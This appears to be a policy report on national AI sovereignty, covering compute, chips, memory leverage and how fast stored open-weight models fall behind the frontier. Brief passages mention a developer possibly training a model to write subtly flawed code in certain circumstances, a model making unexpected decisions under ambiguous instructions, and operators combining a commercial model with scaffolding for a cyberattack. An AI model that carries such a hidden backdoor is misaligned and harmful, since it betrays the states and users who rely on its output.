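On June 8, 2026, four days before the US order to Anthropic, the London start-up Cosine announced a coalition to design what it called Britain's "first fully sovereign frontier AI model." The defense companies involved are BAE Systems, Babcock, the French-owned Thales UK and the Italian-owned Leonardo. Banks, telecom companies and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, are also taking part. They have signed memoranda of understanding about the model's uses and security standards, according to Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026). The announcement does not commit them to buying the model.

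Cosine says the project's compute budget is 500,000 hours of GH200 time on Isambard-AI, which the whole machine could provide in about four days. Renting the same time commercially, at two or three dollars per chip-hour, would cost $1 million to $1.5 million.

By comparison, Mistral trained Large 4 on its chips for about two months, according to 商傳媒, which comes to roughly 5.5 million chip-hours. A Grace Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as a GH200. Lumen's budget is therefore about 4 percent of the compute used to train Large 4, which is well behind the frontier.

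Cosine can work with so little because it plans to "upcycle" an existing model, which normally means taking trained weights, enlarging the network and training it further. The announcement does not name the original model. If its developer is foreign, Britain will have relied on that developer for most of the training, but could still run the finished weights on British computers without anyone's permission.

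The claim of "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure" does not account for the chips. In Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, said that access to the Isambard computer "enables the project, full stop." Isambard runs on Nvidia's hardware and software.

Vodafone joined the coalition in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. Cosine aimed to deliver the model in late 2026, but there was no sign of a release by early December. The Cambridge spinout Flower Labs launched a model in September and presented it as an alternative to American companies' models, according to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

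### What the British armed forces run

Britain's public sector still relies heavily on American-owned technology, as a guest article in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* acknowledges. This includes the Ministry of Defence, which in September 2025 announced a partnership with the American software company Palantir and a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for an isolated system. It is not clear which frontier models British forces use on these systems, or for what.

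The British government has started to prepare for a change of AI supplier. On December 2, 2026, it named the first winners of a scheme to buy from British AI companies, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite received £3.1 million to let the armed forces replace one supplier's model with another's without changing the systems around it, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026). Arondite will add this capability to its Cobalt software, which the Royal Navy and some army and commando units already use to coordinate missions. Doubleword received £2 million to give the government 18 months of access to open-weight models hosted in Britain.

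These contracts are small, but they address the right problem. An American supplier that runs a model for British forces can restrict or stop their access to it, and can often observe how they use it. It can't do this with an open-weight model running on a British government computer. Britain can already download such a model, so the question is how quickly its forces could switch to it.

### The largest clusters compared

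The table converts each cluster into H100 equivalents, using the total processing performance of its chips. It assumes that Mistral's Grace Blackwell chips are GB200s. If they are GB300s, the figure for the first row rises to about 14,000.

| Cluster | Chips | H100 equivalents | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, used to train Large 4 | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | 9,600 | October 2026, running |
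| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | 13,800 GB300 | 52,000 | Announced March 2026 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | July 2025, running |
| One EU gigafactory | About 100,000, type undecided | 380,000 if GB300s | Announced February 2025 |
| OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 450,000 GB200 | 1,100,000 | Planned full size; first part running since September 2025 |

The French cluster known to be running has less than 1 percent of the computing power planned for Abilene, and the British one has about half a percent. Mistral would have nearly 5 percent with all 13,800 of its new chips. Microsoft's Loughton site would be larger than any French or British cluster in the table, but Britain would not control it.

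Running a model takes much less compute than training one. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up about one terabyte. Two servers with eight H200 chips each, costing less than a million dollars in total, would hold a copy and leave enough memory to answer requests. Isambard-AI could run about 270 copies. France and Britain therefore have enough compute to use a model of this class on a large scale, but far too little to train one that competes with the leading American models.

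### An operation that Washington opposed

Suppose France or the United Kingdom sent forces abroad against American wishes, and the United States stopped all AI services and chip deliveries to that country on the first day. The following is inference, because neither government has published a plan for such a case.

France could keep using Mistral's models for planning, analyzing documents and cyber operations, because they run on its own infrastructure and AMIAD's staff know how to work with them. If it needed more compute, it could requisition Mistral's data centers in France. Its existing chips would probably last through an operation of several months. Its cyber units would be at a disadvantage against an opponent that the US government allowed to use the best American models, but probably not against one that also had to rely on open-weight models.

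Britain would lose any services American companies ran for its forces outside isolated systems. It could replace much of this with Large 4 or a Chinese open-weight model, and the AI Security Institute has specialists who could help. But Isambard-AI is a research computer, so the military would have to secure it before using it for secret work. It would also have to connect the new model to its own software. This work might take weeks or months, too long for a sudden crisis, but a government that expected the dispute could do it beforehand.

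France's main advantage in a short operation is that its armed forces already run models on their own systems. Having Mistral as a domestic developer matters less, because Britain can download the same weights. It would matter more over several years, especially if Chinese and American companies stopped publishing their best models. France could then ask Mistral for its next model, while Britain would have to rely on France unless Lumen or another British model became much stronger.

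## National programs in India, Japan and South Korea

India, Japan and South Korea are paying for both large-model development and computers, whereas Britain has mostly bought computers and France has a developer of large models. The 2025 Diffusion Rule placed Japan and South Korea in the favored group and India in the middle one, but all three depend on American chip designs. South Korea, unlike the other two, makes most of the memory used in those chips.

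### India

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, a little over a billion dollars, according to the Government of India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. The mission subsidizes access to privately owned chips instead of building one national supercomputer. Start-ups and academics pay 65 rupees, less than a dollar, to use a chip for an hour, according to PIB, the government's press office. Fourteen providers run the chips in data centers in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru and other cities (Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*).

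By March 2026, the IndiaAI Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 chips, according to NewKerala's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). Some of them may not have been running yet. In mid-2025, providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The pool mixes Nvidia's H100s with weaker chips. Even if all of them were H100s, the pool would have about 3.5 percent of the processing performance planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The government has announced 20,000 more chips.

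Digital India, a government program, acknowledges that such chips are "primarily manufactured in one country," presumably Taiwan. Tata Electronics is building a large chip factory in Gujarat, but it will make older types of chips that cannot replace Nvidia's.

The mission chose 12 model developers from more than 500 proposals, and four of them presented models at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, showed models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch, and later published the weights. Less than a year earlier, it had released a model adapted from one of Mistral's. Construction World reports that some of the Indian models beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents. In general ability, they are far behind the frontier, like the other from-scratch models in the CNAS index.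 The index lists more projects in India than in any other country.

If the chips in India's pool were all H100s, they could run almost 600 copies of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020, and Indian commanders might not trust a rival's model on a secret network. Mistral's Large 4 would be an easier choice politically.

At the Delhi summit, Abu Dhabi's G42 and the American chip designer Cerebras also announced an eight-exaflop supercomputer for India, which would perform eight billion billion operations per second. That is about as fast as 8,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The machine is to be housed in India and follow Indian data rules. One partner is C-DAC, a computing center that the Indian government founded in 1988 after the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer. C-DAC's first machine still depended on foreign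 chips, using British-made processors, and the new one would depend on an American supplier and an Emirati backer.

Published accounts of the mission list start-ups, researchers and "government entities" as its users, but not the armed forces. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni described other Indian-made AI tools, which the army had used to combine intelligence and assess threats during the conflict with Pakistan that May. These were specialized systems, and nothing public suggests that they needed a frontier model.

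The United States has no known way to stop an Indian model that an Indian company runs on chips in India, forbid particular uses of it or see the requests sent to it. It could refuse to sell more chips. A dispute in which it might do so is easier to imagine with India than with Japan or South Korea, because India is not a treaty ally and buys Russian weapons and oil. In August 2025, Washington raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 percent because of the oil purchases.

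### Japan

Japan's industry ministry, METI, began by subsidizing computing time for many developers through its GENIAC program, and has since directed much larger sums to one company. *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* (Jiji Press, December 2025) reported a plan to spend about a trillion yen over five years, with around 300 billion in the first. The program, now called the FRONTia Project, provides 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) in its first year, according to IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026).

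The company, Noetra, has SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda as core members, and 44 companies and organizations have invested in it. Many of its engineers are on loan from them, from the research company Preferred Networks and from AIST, a public research institute, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that a company that appears to be Noetra under an earlier name planned to hire about 100 AI engineers. Noetra's model is intended to serve as a base for robots and other machines, a field where Japanese manufacturers have data that American AI companies lack.

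Noetra had not released that model by early December. The company is training it on a national computing platform that it announced with Nvidia in July. IDC calls the arrangement "a sovereignty built on dependence."

Japan's existing models are small. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial of three of them, from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, on a cloud run by the Japanese company Sakura Internet. The agency wants government purchases to create steady demand for domestic AI, which critics say British policy has failed to do. Its definition of "domestic" is fairly loose, since Fujitsu developed its model, Takane, with the Canadian company Cohere, using Cohere's technology. The version of Takane in the trial has 32 billion parameters, little more than 1 percent of Kimi K3's. Preferred Networks released a newer model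 in June, at less than half the price of comparable ones from OpenAI and others, according to Asia Times.

Japan's best-known public AI computer, AIST's ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, slightly more than the number of GH200s in Britain's Isambard-AI. SoftBank owns over 10,000 Nvidia chips, which the government could presumably requisition in an emergency.

Japan is also trying to control a deeper layer of the supply chain, the manufacture of advanced chips. Rapidus, a company that the government and eight large Japanese companies set up in 2022, is building a foundry in Hokkaido. It made its first test transistors in 2025 with a 2-nanometer-class process, the most advanced generation then entering production, and aims for mass production in 2027. By 2025 the government had approved about 1.7 trillion yen in support, well over Noetra's entire five-year budget.

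In January 2025, the Japanese companies Preferred Networks, Rapidus and Sakura Internet agreed to explore domestic AI infrastructure. If that works, Preferred Networks could design AI processors, Rapidus could manufacture them and Sakura Internet could run them in its data center. That would protect Japan against a refusal by Nvidia or TSMC, but Japan would still depend on the United States. Rapidus licensed its process from IBM and needs American equipment as well as Dutch lithography machines, so Washington could claim the same authority over its chips as it does over those from Taiwan. The chips would also need advanced memory, which would have to come from South Korea or from the American company Micron.

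Japan's defense ministry published its first AI policy in July 2024, with target detection, intelligence analysis and command among its priorities. The ministry has turned partly to domestic suppliers. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, has a research contract with the ministry's procurement agency for AI that combines battlefield reports. Sakana's investors include In-Q-Tel, an American fund that serves the CIA and other US agencies. Preferred Networks works with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan's largest arms manufacturer, though not necessarily on weapons. It is not publicly known which large language models, if any, Japanese forces use in operations.

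A model that the ministry ran on its own computers would be as hard for Washington to interrupt as a French one. Japan is more exposed through its American weapons, which include its F-35 fighters and much of its missile defense. In a serious break with the United States, losing AI services would be one of its smaller military problems.

### South Korea

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a competition to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies and agencies can adapt. It chose five of the fifteen groups that applied. It planned to evaluate them about every six months, drop the weakest and give the others more computing power. The total budget was about $350 million (Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*).

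South Korea counts a model as home-grown only if the team itself trained it from newly initialized weights and no outside license restricts the team's control over it. Teams may use open-source tools. In January 2026 the science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, under this rule because it had used ready-made encoders, the components that turn images and sound into something a language model can process. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry also requires self-developed architectures. Kan and colleagues, however, write that it accepted foreign architectures, and they identify Naver's encoders as coming from Alibaba's Qwen models.

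The rule that teams train every part of a model from scratch tests whether they could build the next one even if foreign companies stopped publishing theirs. Alibaba could not have recalled the encoders, so a Korean army unit could have operated Naver's model as freely as any other. Training from scratch also takes longer and may produce a weaker model.

The second round, in August 2026, had an awkward result. Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, had the highest benchmark score of the four remaining teams and came last overall. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, while the leading American models scored 61 to 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). That is about three-quarters of the best score, and the government had aimed for 95 percent. (These scores should not be set beside Mistral's later ones, because Artificial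 Analysis appears to have rescaled the index in between.)

Experts and users preferred the models from SK Telecom, Upstage and LG to Motif's. SK Telecom finished first with 70.6 points, followed by Upstage with 69.9, LG with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8 (Kim, 2026). Some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of this (안, 2026).

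Kan and colleagues sharply criticize the decision. They estimate that Motif spent only about $15 million on computing, including experiments, and they considered its model the best open-weight model from outside China at the time. South Korea keeps the model because Motif published the weights, but the team could move abroad to find money and chips.

The government has since concluded that the competition cannot reach the frontier. It will still choose two finalists, now in February 2027, but it plans to start a separate frontier program with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in March (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). It will invest the money as equity, and participating companies must match it with private funds, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. At an October press briefing, Vice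 Minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and set the best Chinese open models as the program's target, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. Many Korean workplaces already use those Chinese models, as the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted in September (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*).

Most of the frontier AI funding will go to Nvidia. The 2027 budget plan sets aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of its Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). The chip budget comes to about $285,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and operation. A Vera Rubin chip performs 35 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 140,000. By that measure, the 10,000 chips would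 match about 89,000 H100s, or 8 percent of the Abilene site.

South Korea's government bought about 13,000 GPUs in 2025 and is spending some 2 trillion won on another 10,000 in 2026 (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). In October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that the country would add more than 260,000 NVIDIA GPUs, over 50,000 of them for the government's program and the rest for companies such as Samsung and SK. Korean companies also plan data centers with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. Kan and colleagues expect much of that capacity to go to American AI companies, though Seoul could redirect some of it.

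South Korea has two AI chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, and Samsung's foundry can manufacture advanced chips domestically. Upstage has used FuriosaAI's chips for its model. Kan and colleagues find that both designers are well behind Nvidia in software and scale of deployment. Their chips would be a fallback for running models, but a poor one for training them.

Of the three countries, South Korea has the clearest military use of a national model. SK Telecom has given the defense ministry three compressed versions of its A.X K1 model, which need less memory, and plans to supply the model's successor (안, 2026, *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨*). The company runs its models on defense customers' own closed systems and keeps secret data inside them. Naver, despite its disqualification, is developing a platform that follows a battle through text, speech, video and maps, according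 to 서울신문's *AI가 이끄는 전쟁… 국내 기업 ‘국방 AX’ 경쟁 불붙었다* (2026). 유 (2026) explains in *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표* that security rules and concern over data make foreign AI hard to use in Korean defense, which gives domestic companies an opportunity.

The American restrictions of June 2026 added to the urgency. In July, Bae announced that South Korea would train one of its national models on security data to produce a cybersecurity model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*).

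SK Telecom probably cannot see what the ministry does with A.X K1 on a closed network, and neither the company nor the US government has a known way to stop the model or forbid particular uses. The capability would fall behind as other countries' models improved, and South Korea needs Nvidia's chips to keep up.

### The three programs compared

The table leaves out most privately owned chips, which no public source counts consistently.

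| | India | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in place | Up to 38,231 in the subsidized pool | 6,128 in ABCI 3.0; over 10,000 at SoftBank | About 13,000 from the 2025 government purchase; 10,000 more on order |
| Origin of chips | Mostly American designs made in Taiwan | Nvidia designs made in Taiwan | Nvidia designs made in Taiwan, largely with Korean memory |
| Best domestic model | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, far behind the frontier | Small models far behind the frontier; Noetra's still to come | Motif 3, at about 75 percent of the best American score in August 2026 |
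| Known military use | Specialized tools in the 2025 conflict with Pakistan | Research contracts | A.X K1 supplied to the defense ministry |
| What stops if US supply stops | Rented models at once; growth of the chip pool | Rented models at once; expansion of Noetra's platform | Rented models at once; the frontier program's chip purchases |

### Memory, materials and retaliation

The leading AI chips from Nvidia and AMD do not work without high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor that supplies it with a constant flow of data. Only Micron and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make this memory in large quantities. In 2025 the two Korean companies supplied roughly four-fifths of the world's total. India and Japan have no comparable producer of their own.

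The memory chip industry gives South Korea money to invest in AI and a component that its chip designers would otherwise have to import. If Washington stopped chip deliveries, Seoul could retaliate by stopping memory exports, and Nvidia would be unable to finish most of its new chips once its memory supplies ran out.

Japan could do something similar with materials. Its companies make about 90 percent of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits. Photoresist spoils, so factories cannot store years of it. The government also has direct influence over JSR, one of the leading producers, because a state-backed fund bought the company in 2024.

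Retaliation of this kind has worked before. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need for magnets. Within months the United States lifted its new limits on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a deal that restored some of the supply. A supplier that expects retaliation has a reason not to cut off access, so a state that can withhold something essential is less likely to face a deliberate embargo.

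Unlike China, South Korea and Japan host American troops and rely on American protection against nuclear-armed neighbors. If they embargoed memory or photoresist, Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection as well as withhold chips. It could also cut off the American equipment that Korean memory factories use. A memory embargo would hurt South Korea's own economy too, because semiconductors are its largest export.

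Japan and South Korea have also used export controls against each other. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labor, Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korean factories bought mostly from Japanese companies. The factories kept running because Japan still approved some shipments and Korean companies found other suppliers or made more themselves. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020. South Korea did not give way on the forced-labor dispute for years, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new South Korean government had proposed a settlement. Japan never imposed a complete ban, so the episode does not show how South Korea would have coped with one. It does suggest that suppliers lose customers by threatening them. This applies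 to memory chips as well, where Micron would be the first to gain if South Korean suppliers threatened their customers.

South Korea's leverage also works more slowly than America's. An American company can end access to a rented model within minutes, while a memory embargo would slow deliveries of new chips over months and leave those already in American data centers running. South Korea could do heavy economic damage in a long dispute, but it could not restore a model that its forces needed that week. In June 2026, South Korea's memory and Japan's materials did not help either country's access to Anthropic's newest models. Leverage only helps against a government that is considering whom its actions will hurt, and Washington was not targeting either country.

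So far, South Korea seems to be using its memory to secure chips rather than to threaten anyone. SK Group is buying Nvidia systems that contain SK Hynix memory, and Kan and colleagues believe that Nvidia got favorable prices and large volume commitments for 2027 in return for closer ties. They found no public promise that Korean buyers will get chips ahead of others. If they are right about the prices, Nvidia is also using South Korea's need for chips as leverage over the country's memory makers.

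## What a state keeps after its supplier cuts it off

When a supplier ends access, a state keeps the work it has finished with the model, any weights it has downloaded, its chips and its trained staff. These lose value at very different rates. A repaired flaw in a power company's software can stay repaired for decades, while a downloaded model can be far worse than the newest ones within a year.

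### Finished work

A state keeps what a model has already produced for it, because that output is ordinary data. If an agency used a rented model to write a logistics program, the program runs on the agency's own machines and sends nothing back to the model's developer, who cannot stop it or forbid a particular use. The developer also cannot withdraw or restrict an engineering design or a translated archive that the model produced.

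Software lasts longest, but someone has to maintain it, which may be hard if the model wrote code that nobody on the agency's staff understands. Plans go out of date as forces move. A list of flaws in an opponent's systems loses value as the opponent repairs them. Repairs to a state's own systems last, so an ally that had a strong model for only a few weeks, and used that time to fix its critical infrastructure, would keep most of the benefit.

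Unfinished work is easier to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026, businesses that had built Anthropic's newest models into their daily production stopped mid-task. A customer in that position may have to start again unless it has saved intermediate results on its own computers, which would let it continue the job with another model.

A government that expects a cut-off can use its remaining access to finish as much work as possible. It cannot get answers in advance to questions that first come up during a war, so it also needs its own model to run.

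### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Once a ministry has copied a model's weight files to its own disks, it can run the model without a key, an account or a connection to the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Anyone can copy the files and run them on private systems. AISI treats this mainly as a misuse risk, but it also notes that users get "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate."

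Legal terms have little effect on what a state keeps after a cutoff. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3 under its own license, according to the company's *Kimi K3* page. A ministry that broke the license might face a lawsuit, but the model would keep running.

To keep running a model after its supplier cuts it off, a state needs to have the model's files on its own disks before the dispute begins. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as an API. The state also needs to store the software that loads and runs the model. AMD's (2026) instructions for running Kimi K3, for example, begin with downloading a prepared software package. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend regularly testing the switch from a rented model to a stored one.

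A state that holds a model's weights still has to trust that the developer did not train the model to write subtly flawed code in certain circumstances.

### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them to process each token, a short piece of text. Most of the parameters belong to groups called experts. Nearly every layer has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

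Moonshot publishes most of the weights as 4-bit numbers, which reduces the files from 2.8 to about 1.56 terabytes. In July 2026 AMD showed that a single server with eight of its MI355X chips could run the model. AMD estimates that the weights take up about two-thirds of each chip's memory and that one request of the maximum length, a million tokens, adds another 5 percent. AMD tested the server on a standard set of 1,319 school math problems and made no claims about its speed.

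One server may be enough for a small team of analysts, but not for a whole army. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips for regular service. A state without any data-center chips could still run smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

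### Chips and trained staff

A state's existing chips will probably keep working for longer than any one model stays useful. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the working chips fail each year and the state can't replace them. Half would still work after about six and a half years, so a state that started with twice as many as it needed would have enough until then. A refusal to license new chips would cause trouble sooner if the armed forces wanted to run larger models or more copies of a model. But the same chips can become more useful over time, because small models keep getting better.

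A state keeps its own engineers even if the supplier withdraws the ones it provided. Much of what the state's engineers know carries over from one model to another, such as how to test a model, connect it to a database and notice its mistakes. RUSI argues that operator skill and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, are both crucial. Its example is the cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the operators combined an ordinary commercial model with their own scaffolding. If they had lost access to that model, they could have connected the scaffolding to another, although a weaker one might have failed more often.

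After a cut-off, a state's own staff also have to do the work the supplier used to do. Woodward and Rogoyski note Moonshot's warning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and its advice that users set explicit limits. A ministry that runs the model alone needs people who can set and enforce those limits. It could lose them, since AI specialists tend to move to countries with better infrastructure.

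### How far open models trail closed ones

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

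When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because the model stayed the same. A new open release can shorten the lag again, so a state that can still download new models is much better off than a state that has to rely on an old one.

Other measures of general ability give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

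The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In July, AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated that its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The two organizations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates such a lag in practice. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploit development, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent but well below the leading American models. It also got only about 60 percent as far as those American models through a simulated corporate network. The network had no active defenders, and Kimi K3's overall rating came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so these results are only a rough guide to how it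 would perform in a real conflict.

K3.1 Pro is stronger in general. At its launch in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But Moonshot deliberately reduced its hacking ability before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so its general score probably overstates its value to a military cyber unit.

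Public benchmark scores may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If the US government uses unreleased American models, its lead over a state with open weights is longer than any of these figures.

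### Governments that could stop the next release

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing might forbid new releases if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Other states would then turn first to American developers for newer models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and was about six months behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Losing access to new Chinese models would therefore set a state back by about three months at first, and by more if American companies released open-weight models less often.

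The US government has also considered restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two public objections in July 2026, after reports that it might limit access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the government to distinguish between a model that a Chinese company operates remotely and a published model that a user runs locally. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were making the opposite case to officials that week.

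Model weights already stored in Warsaw or Jakarta would remain there after an American restriction. But the restriction could stop American cloud companies from hosting the models, which would affect any state that had the weights but too few chips of its own. The US government could also require chip buyers to avoid Chinese models, much as G42 had to give up Huawei equipment, and that could leave one government in control of both a state's rented models and its fallback.

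### A worked example of decay

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled human would need. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long human experts take on each task, then fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success.

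Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

If that pace continues, a model that stays the same for *t* months falls behind the frontier by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6). After a year the factor is 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, so if the old model succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, a current one succeeds half the time on hundred-hour tasks. If the model was already three months old when the state stored it, this factor is multiplied by about 1.8, as in the last column of the table.

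| Months without a newer model | Factor behind, if the model began at the frontier | Factor behind, if it began three months back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 10 | 18 |

The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change would put the factor for one year between about 8 and 13. The horizons are less certain partly because few humans have attempted the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

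The pace of progress may change. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, and at that rate they would grow by a factor of only 3.3 in a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability.

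A full year without a newer model is close to the worst case. After an American cut-off, a state could still download new Chinese and French models, so it would stay several months behind the leading models. It would be stuck with an old model only if developers everywhere stopped publishing weights, or if it could no longer obtain or run new models.

A tenfold difference on METR's measure does not mean a tenfold difference in military power, because the measure covers mainly software tasks, and models do less well where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judging whether an enemy's retreat is a trap is probably more like that task than like writing code. Armies also need ammunition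 and trained soldiers, which a better model can't replace. A longer time horizon adds little when the job is short, such as summarizing an intercepted radio call.

### Short operations and long contests

During a two-month operation, a state with a frozen model would fall behind by a factor of about 1.5 on METR's measure, which is unlikely to decide the outcome. The state would begin with tested software, finished plans and staff who knew their tools. Its main difficulty would be moving work from the rented model to the frozen one, unless it had practiced the switch.

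In a contest lasting several years, getting newer models becomes more important than which models a state started with. Suppose two states keep searching each other's networks for weaknesses. A defender can run the same model over its own software repeatedly, but each search will probably find fewer new flaws, because the model has already found most of what it can. An opponent with a newer model may find flaws that the old one always missed. The defender can compensate for a while with more staff, stricter security rules and fewer internet connections, but eventually it needs a better model.

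How long a frozen model remains useful depends as much on the opponent as on the time since the cutoff. Like Iran's F-14s against Iraq, it can last for years against an opponent that also lacks access to frontier models.

### Is a lagging model enough for most military work?

Much military work is office work, such as drafting orders, reading reports, scheduling repairs and filling in spreadsheets, and there is a good case for using a lagging model for it. In a comparison by Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, Kimi K3 scored 34.8 on a spreadsheet test and Claude Fable 5 scored 34.7. Kimi K3 scored higher on reasoning over long documents, with 74.7 against 70.0, but lower on questions about a large collection of office files, with 63.3 against 69.9. Developers choose which results to publish, but these differences are small enough that many users would hardly notice them.

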